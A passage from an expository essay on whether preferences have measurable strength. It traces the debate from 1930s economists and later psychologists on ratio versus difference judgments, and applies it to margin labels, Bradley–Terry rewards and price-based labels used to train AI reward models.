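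The model may describe people better, but it is much less useful for training. A reward model gives each response one number, so the gaps between its scores always add up, and it could not reproduce the doctor's three judgments. The weaker theory is more useful for checking labels, because Gerasimou gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite, possibly incomplete record of choices and intensity ratings to fit such a function, and margin labels are a record of this kind. Labels that failed even this test would be hard to interpret as strengths of preference.

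### What a ranking already implies

*Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that ordinal utility, which records only a ranking, contains some information about differences, contrary to the textbook view. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the improvement from C to A is larger than the improvement from B to A on every scale that respects the ranking. More generally, a ranking determines a comparison in two situations: when one change is an improvement and the other a worsening, and when one change lies inside the other.

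The ten improvements among the five cities form 45 pairs. In 25 of them, one improvement lies inside the other, so the ranking alone determines which is larger. In the other 20, the improvements are separate, adjacent or partly overlapping, so the doctor has to judge strength of preference. In the medical example, the ranking leaves open only whether C to B is a larger improvement than B to A.

Baccelli also works through the 24 possible rankings of four distinct outcomes a, b, c and d. In 8 of them, the ranking doesn't determine whether the change ab or the change cd is larger. That fraction understates how much is missing from preference data, because margin labels grade improvements, whereas half of the 24 rankings make one change an improvement and the other a worsening. Of the 12 rankings in which both changes are improvements or both are worsenings, 8 don't determine which change is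 larger.

The comparisons of differences that a ranking determines satisfy sign reversal, weak monotonicity and the Archimedean condition. Baccelli uses this to argue against the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 view that weak monotonicity is an arbitrary restriction. Baccelli concludes that if any condition marks a full scale, it is completeness alone, the ability to compare every pair of differences. Baccelli also suggests that Gerasimou's model may be too general to explain the step from a ranking to a scale, since it can violate conditions that every ranking already satisfies.

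*Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato, 2012) gives conditions under which a family of scales can represent incomplete comparisons. One improvement counts as larger than another only if it is larger on every scale in the family. The doctor's ranking of ten improvements leaves such a family, and Boston is more than halfway from Ann Arbor to San Francisco on every scale in it. An analyst can rely on that conclusion without choosing a score for Boston.

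However, a rater who fills in the missing comparisons may still not produce a scale. Each of the doctor's three judgments is consistent with the ranking of the cities, because each compares improvements that the ranking does not order. The judgments are contradictory only when taken together. Answering every question makes the comparisons complete, but the new answers must also satisfy weak monotonicity, and the ranking cannot ensure that they will.

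## Why did economists of the 1930s reject preference intensity?

Alt proved his theorem in 1936, just as leading economists were removing preference intensity from their theory. They had several reasons, and not all of them apply to asking a rater how much better one response is than another.

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras treated utility as a quantity of satisfaction. In *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, the historian Ivan Moscati argues that they wanted a unit of utility and ratios between utilities, and did not focus on ranking differences. Economists now call a utility function "cardinal" if it is an interval scale, which Jevons and Walras were not looking for. *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (Moscati, 2013) traces this modern concept to a discussion that the Italian economist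 Vilfredo Pareto began and that intensified between 1934 and 1938, so economists worked out the concept in the same years that they were rejecting it.

### Demand needs only a ranking

In his *Manual of Political Economy*, Pareto remarked that a consumer faced with four baskets of goods might know whether moving from x to w would satisfy them more than moving from z to y. Baccelli and Mongin explain that Pareto excluded such difference comparisons because he thought them too imprecise for science. He also did not need them, since he had shown that consumers' behavior reveals only a scale of preferences.

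Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, rebuilt the theory of demand on that result. Someone's successive positions could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or equally 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. They wrote that, as far as behavior can show, "any such series would do absolutely as well as any other".

This was awkward for the older theory, which relied on marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. Suppose a consumer ranks baskets of x loaves of bread and y glasses of wine by the product xy. Each formula below gives the same ranking:

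| Utility formula | Marginal utility of bread | Effect of more bread on it | Effect of more wine on it | Wine needed to replace a little bread, per loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | y | None | Rises | y/x |
| (xy)² | 2xy² | Rises | Rises | y/x |
| −1/(xy) | 1/(x²y) | Falls | Falls | y/x |

Only the third formula has diminishing marginal utility. Pareto and the British economist Francis Edgeworth had defined two goods as complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and as competitive if having more of one lowers the other's marginal utility. By that definition, bread and wine are complementary under the first two formulas and competitive under the third, although the consumer's preferences are the same under all three.

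The last column does not change. Hicks and Allen call this quantity the marginal rate of substitution, and it is all they need. A consumer with 2 loaves and 6 glasses of wine would trade a little bread for wine at 3 glasses per loaf. With 1 loaf and 12 glasses, a basket they like equally well, the rate is 12. The rate rises as wine replaces bread, and Hicks and Allen use this rise in place of the old law of diminishing marginal utility. In equilibrium, the consumer's rate equals the ratio of the two prices, so a theorist can work out purchases from the ranking and the prices.

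The argument shows only that intensity doesn't affect what people buy at given prices. People may still have intensities, and someone may need to know them for another purpose.

### Rich and poor

In the *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked an argument for redistribution. The argument starts from the claim that the more income someone has, the less they value an extra pound. It concludes that a rich person gets less from that pound than a poor person would, so moving it from the rich person to the poor person raises total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer.

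Robbins objected to comparing satisfaction between people. If we disagree about whether A prefers n to m, we can ask A, or watch what A does. But suppose we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Asking them won't help, because each may claim to be more satisfied, and neither can look into the other's mind. We could examine their blood, but "that would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins accepted that a society may decide to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he denied that science could justify the decision.

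None of this is an argument against comparing differences within one person's preferences. The first edition of the *Essay* says that economic analysis need not assume magnitudes that can be compared "as between individual scales". Robbins cut those four words from the second edition in 1935, and the shorter sentence can easily be read as rejecting intensity in general.

Robbins's later views were milder. In 1953 he replied to Dennis Robertson, a Cambridge economist who wanted to keep cardinal utility, in an article translated into Spanish as *Las opiniones de Robertson sobre la utilidad y el objeto de la economía* (1956). Robbins wrote that he found it perfectly intelligible to say that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein by less than he preferred the Holbein to a Munnings. He doubted only that such judgments implied measurement. *The Cardinalist Manifesto* (Andreas, 2010) calls Robbins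 a cardinalist who objected to comparisons between people. That seems too strong, since Robbins admitted in the same reply that he preferred ordinal concepts.

### Lange's claim and Alt's repair

In 1934, the Polish economist Oskar Lange took up Pareto's remark about transitions. He claimed that if people can rank transitions between baskets as well as the baskets themselves, their utility function is determined except for its zero and unit.

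Suppose the differences in u match a person's comparisons, and we replace u with some increasing function F(u). To preserve every comparison, F must turn equal differences into equal differences. If it does this everywhere on the scale, F must be a straight line, which can change only the zero and the unit.

But with only a few options, such as the doctor's five cities, the comparisons don't constrain F at every point. Basu's *Determinateness of the Utility Function* (1982) defends the inference within the 1930s framework, because economists then tacitly assumed an unrestricted domain. In modern choice theory, the inference is not valid in general, but it is valid if utility is continuous and the set of options is connected, which roughly means that the set has no gaps.

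Lange also started from a utility function, so he assumed that the person's comparisons would fit one. The young doctor's three contradictory judgments about cities showed that they might not. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had expressed such comparisons as a formal relation in 1926, but without a proper set of axioms. Alt supplied axioms for the comparisons themselves and proved that comparisons satisfying them yield an interval scale.

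Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, give an example of the kind of judgment that Alt's result starts from: someone prefers $10 to nothing more strongly than they prefer $110 to $100. Most people would probably share this judgment, but they would choose the larger sum in both cases, so their choices between these sums do not reveal the difference in strength.

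In 1935 R. G. D. Allen, Hicks's co-author, objected to Lange that ranking increments of preference was "something quite new", because the assumption "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". Allen thought the assumption could rest only on introspection or on questioning other people about their experience.

In *The Numerical Representation of Ordered Classifications and the Concept of Utility*, Samuelson (1938) objected instead that even a complete ranking of transitions gives a scale only if it also satisfies weak monotonicity, which he thought an arbitrary restriction. People may judge each change from its own starting point, so there is little reason to expect their rankings of successive changes to agree with their rankings of the combined changes.

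Allen ruled out a whole kind of evidence. Samuelson's objection matters more to anyone collecting margin labels because he identified a condition that raters' answers could satisfy or violate.

Robbins raised a related doubt in 1953. He argued that even if someone can find a point B where moving from A to B seems exactly equal to moving from B to C, it does not follow that the interval from A to C is twice the interval from A to B, because judging two intervals equal does not show that they can be added. Likewise, if a Rembrandt and a Titian seem equally important, owning both need not give twice the pleasure of owning one.

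The point about paintings is right, but difference measurement adds successive improvements, from A to B and then from B to C, and doesn't require a value for A and B together. The improvement from A to C is twice the improvement from A to B if the two steps are equal. Robbins was right that one judgment of equality does not justify this arithmetic, which also needs the other axioms. He ended by asking whether an authority such as Hicks thought it impossible to rank differences and, if not, whether such a ranking implied cardinal measurement. Alt had shown 17 years earlier that it does, given the further axioms.

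### Which objections apply outside demand theory?

The argument that intensity is unnecessary holds for the theory of demand, but it fails for tasks that need more than a ranking. Abdellaoui and colleagues list several, including decisions under risk, choices over time, utilitarian judgments of welfare and measures of quality of life in medicine. Training a language model to raise its average reward is another.

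Robertson objected to the claim that he could keep cardinal utility but could say nothing with it that he couldn't say without it. He didn't mind people telling him that cardinal utility was false, since they could still argue about that. He wanted to compare people's utilities for questions such as tax policy, and did not see how to do so without measuring them. Robbins replied that even if a theory of welfare needs cardinal utility, that doesn't show that people's judgments are cardinal. Samuelson wasn't persuaded either, and joked in a 1963 eulogy, quoted in *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), that Robertson "could almost make you believe in such absurd things as cardinal utility".

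One objection was that preference intensity is unobservable, but whether it is depends on what counts as an observation. Allen counted only choices. Robbins, in the *Essay*, accepted asking a person as a scientific way to settle what that person prefers, and by that standard the person's answer to "how much more?" is also evidence. In 1953 he agreed with Robertson that economists should not restrict themselves to observable behavior, since nobody could explain a speculative market without referring to what traders expect.

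Others kept the restriction. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, argues in the Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* that differences in rank may interest psychologists but are irrelevant to economics, because acts of choice reveal only rankings. A margin label is an answer to a question rather than an act of choice, so Rothbard's test would exclude it from a theory built only on choices. That does not make the answer meaningless, but it is reasonable to want some check that such answers are consistent with one another.

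**Intensity is illegitimate in welfare judgments.** Robbins's argument about comparisons between people still applies even if every rater has a perfect interval scale. Each scale has its own zero and unit, so multiplying one rater's scores by ten would still represent that rater correctly but would change the group's total. Hicks and Allen expected the older theories of public finance to return as a special case that depends on "a particular ethical postulate". Ng (1997) argues in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* that economists are biased against both cardinal utility and comparisons between people. However, the two need separate defenses, and measuring how much better one rater finds one response than another requires no comparison between people.

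### Cardinal utility comes back through gambles

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a cardinal scale from a ranking of lotteries. This seemed to answer Allen's objection, because people can choose between lotteries. Some economists concluded that the new scale was the old utility, and that differences in u measured how strongly people preferred one outcome to another.

The expected utility formula was already two centuries old, but it had originally worked in the opposite direction, using the value people place on money to explain their choices about gambles. Peter Fishburn's *Expected Utility* describes how the mathematician Gabriel Cramer applied it to a game proposed by Nicholas Bernoulli. The game pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, though nobody would pay a fortune to play.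 Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and he suggested √x as the utility of x dollars. The game's average utility is then about 2.41, the utility of about $6.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out utility numbers from preferences between gambles, whereas Cramer had started with a view about how much money is worth to people and used it to work out what a gamble should be worth.

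In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two procedures whose results economists had both called "utility". One asks people about satisfaction without risk, and the other observes their choices under risk. The results can differ, as the medical rater's two scores for answer B did. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that the statistician Leonard Savage warned that same year against confusing the new risk-based function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

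According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, the eventual consensus was that u is cardinal in the mathematical sense but is not the older index of how good things are.

In a 1958 passage quoted by Econlib, William Baumol called the von Neumann–Morgenstern index "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense. He was right that the theory uses the index to rank lotteries, and that nobody has to interpret its gaps as strengths of preference. But the index is not ordinal in the way that Hicks and Allen's numbers are. Squaring every lottery's expected utility keeps the lotteries in the same order, but squaring the utilities of the outcomes before averaging can change that order. In the medical example, squaring the outcomes' utilities would lower answer B's from 0.8 to 0.64, and the formula would then wrongly predict that the rater accepts a gamble with a 70% chance of A.

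## Can choices reveal strength of preference, or only introspection?

Allen and Rothbard took it for granted that choices reveal only a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin treat this as one of three separate claims that make up ordinalism, the doctrine that economics needs only ordinal utility:

- A utility function only represents preferences and has no meaning of its own.
- Preferences only rank options.
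- Choices only inform an observer about that ranking.

If preferences only rank options, choices can reveal only a ranking. But someone can believe that preferences also have strengths and still deny that choices reveal them. On Baccelli and Mongin's reading, Lange held this position, accepting difference comparisons but leaving them to introspection. Patrick Suppes also believed that people have strengths of preference, but he thought the right choices could reveal them. He had no objection to introspection, but he thought that choices allowed more secure measurement.

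Baccelli and Mongin test Suppes's proposals by asking whether each one involves a genuine choice and, if so, whether that choice measures strength of preference or something else. Choices between lotteries fail the second test, because they also reflect attitudes to risk.

### What would the question mean?

Machina said he would respond to a question about strength of preference by asking what it meant. As Smith and Dyer explain, the worry is that such judgments do not correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical. For example, a young doctor who prefers a job in San Francisco to one in Boston, and one in Chicago to one in Ann Arbor, will make the same choices whichever preference is stronger. A related criticism is that these judgments are unnecessary for helping people choose.

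Dyer replies that, in his experience, people are quite willing to compare improvements, and he thinks this reflects an intuitive sense that value is measurable. This is weak evidence, since people also answer vague questions, and two people may understand the same question differently.

A better reply to the objection that strength-of-preference judgments are unnecessary is that analysts already rely on them, often without noticing. In a 1998 study for the US Air Force, analysts scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes and had project teams agree on whether each attribute's value curve was straight, bent or S-shaped. A curve's shape means nothing if any increasing transformation of it would do just as well, so the teams must have been judging differences in value.

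The most direct answer to Machina would be to name a choice that depends on which of two improvements is larger.

### Choosing between two improvements

Suppes and Winet's example of household appliances shows how a choice can reveal strength of preference. A housewife owns a toaster and a waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she trades the toaster, then replacing it with a waffle iron is a bigger improvement for her than replacing the waxer with a blender. Here, "the larger improvement" means the one she would choose if she could have only one.

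Baccelli and Mongin conclude that, of the kinds of choice Suppes considered, only choices like this one pass both tests. But nobody volunteers for a trade that leaves them worse off, so an experimenter would have to force people to choose between two bad trades. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments on choice are always artificial, and that sign reversal makes the forced choice unnecessary because the experimenter can ask about the opposite trades, which are improvements, and reverse the answer. They accept that the housewife would need a material reason to answer truthfully.

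They also say that these trades avoid the assumptions about separability that payment in money requires. That seems too generous. After trading, the housewife owns either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender, so she is really choosing between two sets of goods. Her choice shows which improvement is larger if she takes the first set exactly when

v(waffle iron) + v(waxer) > v(toaster) + v(blender).

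Economists applied the same algebra to pairs of coin flips. The way goods work together can distort the answer here, just as attitudes to gambling can with coin flips. If she likes toast with a smoothie, she may choose the toaster and blender even though she would find the waffle iron the bigger improvement by itself.

Developers could ask a similar question about chatbots by showing a rater poor responses to two prompts and letting the rater choose only one to improve. Answers to unrelated questions probably affect each other's value less than kitchen appliances do. Suppes never ran the experiment with appliances, and in 1965 he and Luce wrote that they knew of no experiments of this kind.

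### Giving up something else

Another way to measure an improvement is by what someone would sacrifice for it. Smith and Dyer show how this can go wrong with an example about health. Suppose that a person's value function for a life of l years at quality q, with consumption held fixed, is

v = q × √l.

Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is perfect health, and the longest life is 50 years. For a life of any given length, value rises in proportion to quality, so the intuitive midpoint between 0.2 and 1 is 0.60.

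The trade-off method defines the midpoint differently. It is the quality m for which someone with 50 years to live would give up the same number of years, d, to go from 0.2 to m as to go from m to 1. This requires two indifferences:

0.2 × √50 = m × √(50 − d)

m × √50 = 1 × √(50 − d)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 0.2/m = m. So m is √0.2, or 0.447, and d is 40 years.

The person would give up 40 years for either improvement, but on their own value function the second is 2.2 times as large as the first (0.553 against 0.247). Years are not a constant unit, because losing 40 years of perfect health is worse than losing 40 years at a quality of 0.447.

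The person's trade-offs are coherent. They fit the scale ln q + ½ ln l, which ranks every life as v does, so no choice between sure outcomes could show that 0.447 is the wrong midpoint. Trade-offs measure strength of preference only if an improvement in one attribute is equally large whatever the levels of the others, a condition Smith and Dyer call difference independence. This condition is itself about strength of preference, so choices between sure outcomes cannot establish it. The housewife's trades need a similar assumption. Choices can therefore give Machina's question a meaning only when combined with a judgment about strength of preference, which he might also refuse to make.

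Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the careful method, and they are not sure that people considered the trade-offs even there. Most analysts ask for the intuitive midpoint instead, which is fine if difference independence holds. If it does not, as in the health example, using 0.60 in a formula that adds separate scores for quality and years can rank lives wrongly.

### Counting how often people choose

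The economist Gérard Debreu in 1958, and the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak in 1959, studied scales based on how often a person makes each choice. On such a scale, the improvement from x to w is at least as large as the improvement from z to y if the person chooses w over x at least as often as y over z. Bradley–Terry rewards form a scale of this kind.

Baccelli and Mongin recount a counterexample that Savage gave in a letter to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favoring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle, but he never hesitates between the two bicycles.

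Suppose that when the boy "slightly" prefers one option, he chooses it 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the pony 0.2 above the ordinary bicycle and the better bicycle 0.2 above the pony. The gap between the bicycles is 0.4, which predicts that the boy takes the better one about 60% of the time, but he always takes it. Ponies and bicycles are hard to compare, whereas one bicycle is plainly better than the other, so the frequencies reflect how easy each comparison is as well as how much the boy cares.

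Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling error works in the same way. Correcting the error produces about the same Bradley–Terry gap as correcting dangerous medical advice, because both choices are easy. Near-unanimity shows that people are sure which response is better, but they can be just as sure when the improvement is trivial.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that would make the Bradley-Terry model correct. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair.

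The spelling error shows why that last assumption is implausible. An annotator's tastes in tone or length apply equally to both versions and cancel out, so almost no bias remains to outweigh even a tiny improvement. The gap inferred from a win rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. The gap for a 99% win rate is 4.2 times the gap for a 75% win rate with a logistic curve, but 3.4 times with a normal curve.

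Preference datasets rarely show how often people choose one response over another, since most responses appear in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with a public arena that ranks chatbots by users' votes, where 130 models had averaged over 26,000 comparisons each.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. Correct ranking is enough when a system generates several responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest reward, but not when training averages rewards over many prompts, or over good and bad responses a model might give to the same prompt.

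### Timing the choice

People often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in value, the faster the evidence builds up. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models without asking annotators any extra questions.

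Response times also depend on the length of the text and the annotator's reading speed and tiredness. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length. It ranks the choices in each group by speed and trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger gap between the rewards of the two texts. It uses only the order of the times, not the number of seconds. For a group with only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

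In simulations where response times depended on strength of preference, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 annotators, and also tested other signals of strength. They scored the reward models on RewardBench 2.

| Signal used to order the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
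| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were too long to be informative, because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers. For the median annotator, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators.

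A simpler task might give better results, but response speed, like choice frequency, can reflect how easy a difference is to notice rather than how much it matters. A rater may spot a spelling error at a glance but need several minutes to find a wrong dose. If speed were the measure, the preference for correct spelling would appear stronger than the preference for the correct dose.

Stated strength, a two-grade margin label, raised the score by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Agreement helped more, but some of that gain may come from the additional annotators, because it used four annotators per pair while the ordinary model learned from one annotator's choice.

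### Asking for a price

Measuring improvements in money makes them comparable across prompts, which rankings within each prompt do not. Whitfill and Slocum prove that such rankings are not enough with an example of two models that differ on only two prompts, where Model 1 is better on the first and Model 2 is better on the second. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt and still prefer different models, because one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their rankings would be identical, so an algorithm given only those rankings must return the same model to both and be wrong for one of them.

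Whitfill and Slocum also show that a reward function can have a different zero for each prompt but must use the same unit for all prompts. Margin labels could provide that unit if "significantly better" meant an equally large improvement on every prompt, but the rules for HelpSteer2-Preference make that doubtful.

Whitfill and Slocum collected their 25,000 judgments from five hired labelers, who stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. For some of the data, labelers instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Pricing took about 6–10% longer than ranking alone. On a small shared set, the labelers' answers matched about 67% of the time.

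The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum say that real payments would be ideal, but they cite research in experimental economics which found that hypothetical payments give broadly similar results. A hypothetical purchase is enough to give the question a meaning, as Machina demanded, but it would not have satisfied Allen, who wanted acts of choice.

The best evidence for the prices comes from a small experiment. Labelers ranked and priced responses to three prompts, then said which they preferred of two models that differed only on those prompts. An algorithm using the prices selected the model the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for an algorithm using the rankings. The algorithms disagreed in only 48 cases. The one using prices was correct in 44 of these and the one using rankings in 16, with both counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent.

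Like the housewife, these labelers weighed an improvement in one place against improvements elsewhere, so the result supports adding prices across prompts. The experiment included no questions about gambles.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the real data. When trained on prices, it won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.8% when trained on rankings. Both scores are low and they report no margin of error, so this is modest evidence. On held-out pairs, the two versions favored the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair counted in proportion to its price, the version trained on prices scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the version trained on prices did worse (55.6% against 66.7%), as expected if it put more weight on higher-priced improvements.

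Their observation that the stated prices do not follow a logistic distribution is a weaker argument against Bradley–Terry rewards. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the logistic distribution describes the annotators' biases about a given pair and does not restrict how the sizes of improvements vary from pair to pair.

### Where linear utility enters

Even without risk, the usual method of measuring strength of preference by prices assumes that value is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth the same. Smith and Dyer imagine that the doctor is indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, after adjusting for the cost of living. Living in Los Angeles is then worth $20,000 a year to her. But if extra money matters less to her as her salary rises, she will pay more for the same move when she earns more. A dollar then doesn't measure a fixed amount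 of value, just as a year didn't in the health example.

Whitfill and Slocum need risk utility itself to be linear in money. If r is the reward whose expected value ranks models correctly, and m is the money someone has, the utility of receiving response y is then

U(y, m) = r(y) + m.

Let w be the most this person would pay to replace y with a better response y′. At that price they are indifferent, so

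r(y′) + m − w = r(y) + m,

which gives w = r(y′) − r(y). Each price is therefore a difference in risk utility, and with enough prices a regression recovers r up to its zero and unit.

But other utilities fit the same prices. Suppose that

U(y, m) = g(s(y) + m),

where s is a score for each response and g is any increasing function. Indifference now gives w = s(y′) − s(y), whatever the shape of g and however much money the person has. The prices reveal s. But if g is curved, s is not the person's risk utility.

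The medical rater, who would pay $6 to go from C to B and $4 to go from B to A, could be such a person. Then s is 0 for C, 6 for B and 10 for A. Let g(t) = 1 − e^(−0.19t), and measure money relative to what the rater has now. The risk utilities are then 0, 0.68 and 0.85, which puts B 80% of the way from C to A. The rater would pay the same prices at any level of wealth, as the linear formula predicts. A reward model fitted to those prices would put B at 60%, and collecting more prices for guaranteed improvements would not reveal the error.

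## When people judge differences, are they judging differences or ratios?

In the last example, prices and risk utility differed because of the rater's attitude to money and risk. Another gap can arise earlier, from how a rater compares two answers. Fitting a value function to margin labels assumes that raters subtract one value from the other. They might divide instead, since "significantly better" could mean either a large difference or a large ratio.

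Suppose four answers have values of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The table lists the six pairs by ratio, largest first.

| Pair | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 and 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

The pair (2, 1) has a larger ratio than (6, 4) but a smaller difference. Someone who judged both ratios and differences correctly would rank the two pairs in one order by ratio and in the opposite order by difference. Yet in many experiments, people rank pairs in nearly the same order whether they are asked "how many times?" or "how much more?".

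### One comparison or two?

Psychologists came to this problem because two ways of measuring sensation gave conflicting results. In one, people rate tones or weights on a scale with a fixed number of categories. In the other, they choose numbers in proportion to how intense each one seems. Plotting the two resulting scales against each other gives a curve instead of a straight line. Stevens trusted the second method and thought category ratings were biased.

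In 1961, the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it whether they are asked for a difference or a ratio. On this view, the two scales differ because experimenters interpret one set of answers as differences and the other as ratios. Torgerson thought no experiment could show which interpretation was right, so choosing one would be a "decision, not a discovery" (quoted in Hagerty and Birnbaum, 1978, *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*).

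Early experiments could not test whether people make the same comparison when asked for ratios as when asked for differences, because participants compared every stimulus with the same standard. With a standard of 1, stimuli of 2, 4 and 6 come in the same order by ratio and by difference. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and colleagues varied both members of each pair, so that the two orders would differ if people judged ratios and differences as instructed.

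Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, reanalyzed nine experiments that asked for both ratio and difference judgments. People compared the heaviness of weights, the loudness of tones, pitch over two ranges, the darkness of gray papers and of dot patterns, the likeableness of adjectives, and how far east or west American cities lie. In all nine, the ratio and difference judgments put the pairs in very nearly the same order.

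The psychologists Stanley Rule and D. W. Curtis proposed the rival theory, and they held that a reported ratio overstates the ratio a person feels. By their average estimate, someone who reports "seven times" feels a ratio of 7^(1/1.47), or 3.76. Even after this correction, ratios and differences should rank many pairs differently. Birnbaum fitted both theories to the data, and the subtraction theory fit better in all nine experiments.

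The ratio theory could do about as well only if the exponent rose from 1.47 to more than 3. At an exponent of 3, a reported ratio of seven shrinks to 1.9. Over such a narrow range, the ratios between evenly spaced values fall in almost the same order as the differences. Birnbaum conceded that no experiment could exclude a tiny effect of the instructions, but these experiments are evidence against an effect as large as the ratio theory predicts.

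Hardin and Birnbaum (1990), in *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, had 50 students compare occupations and again found that the ratio and difference questions put the pairs in the same order. They also varied the examples in the instructions for the ratio question. The median student judged a physician to be 4 times as prestigious as a trash collector when the largest example was "four times", and 64 times as prestigious when it was "sixty-four times".

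Hardin and Birnbaum attribute this to students treating the examples as equally spaced categories. If the examples are ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, each step up in felt difference doubles the answer, so judging by subtraction produces numbers that look like ratios. When raters are asked how many times better a response is, any examples they see will probably influence their answers.

### Why one rank order cannot decide

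Even if both questions produce the same order, people could be using division for both. For positive values,

a/b ≥ c/d exactly when log a − log b ≥ log c − log d.

A ratio model on a scale s is therefore a difference model on log s, and a difference model on s is a ratio model on eˢ. The natural logarithms of 1, 2, 4 and 6 are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.79, and the differences between these logarithms rank the six pairs in the table in the same order as the ratios of the original numbers.

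The axioms for difference comparisons cannot show whether people judge differences or ratios, because comparisons of ratios satisfy them too. The uniqueness theorem applies only after we decide to represent the judgments by differences. Petrusic, Baranski and Kennedy had people memorize labels for a set of lengths and then choose which of two labeled pairs was more alike. The choices satisfied axioms for comparing differences, but people judging ratios would have satisfied them as well.

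Hagerty and Birnbaum's data illustrate the equivalence. They asked 23 students to compare the likeableness of people described by single adjectives. For the difference question, students used a nine-point scale, similar to a margin label, that ran up to liking one person "very, very much more" than the other. Scores fitted to the ratio answers put sincere at 2.67, excited at 1.45, thrifty at 1.40 and mean at 0.36. By subtraction, sincere and excited are further apart (1.22) than thrifty and mean (1.04). But most students judged thrifty and mean to be further apart, which matches the ratios of the scores (3.9 for thrifty to mean and 1.8 for sincere to excited).

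Taking logarithms of the ratio scores removes most of the conflict. In the table below, the third column contains these logarithms, adjusted to have the same end points as the fourth column. The fourth column contains the scores from models based on subtraction, averaged over all six tasks the students performed.

| Adjective | Ratio score | Logarithm, adjusted | Subtraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
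| Cruel | 0.31 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Irritating | 0.49 | −1.12 | −1.02 |
| Clumsy | 0.88 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Hesitant | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Thrifty | 1.40 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Capable | 1.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Sincere | 2.67 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

### Comparing one difference with another

To find out which operation people use, Hagerty and Birnbaum also had the students compare one pair of adjectives with another pair. In one task the students judged the ratio of two differences in likeableness, and in another they judged the difference between two differences. This time the rank order of their judgments differed between the two tasks.

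In the first of these tasks, as the second difference gets smaller, the students' positive answers rise and their negative answers fall. This is the pattern we would expect if they divided the first difference by the second. If they subtracted the second from the first, every answer would rise, so no model based only on subtraction can reproduce the pattern.

In two further tasks, the students judged the ratio of two ratios and the difference between two ratios. Their answers to both looked like differences between differences. They divided only when comparing two differences. Veit reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of experiments in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?*

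A likely reason is that differences have a natural zero. We can ask how many times as far Philadelphia is from San Francisco as from Denver, because a distance of zero means the same place. But we can't say how many times as far east Philadelphia is as Denver until someone chooses a point to count as zero.

These results give some reason to prefer subtraction for the simple judgments. One could replace s with t = eˢ throughout, so that comparing j with i means taking tⱼ/tᵢ. The ratio of the difference between j and i to the difference between l and k would then become

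(tⱼ/tᵢ)^(1/(sₗ − sₖ)),

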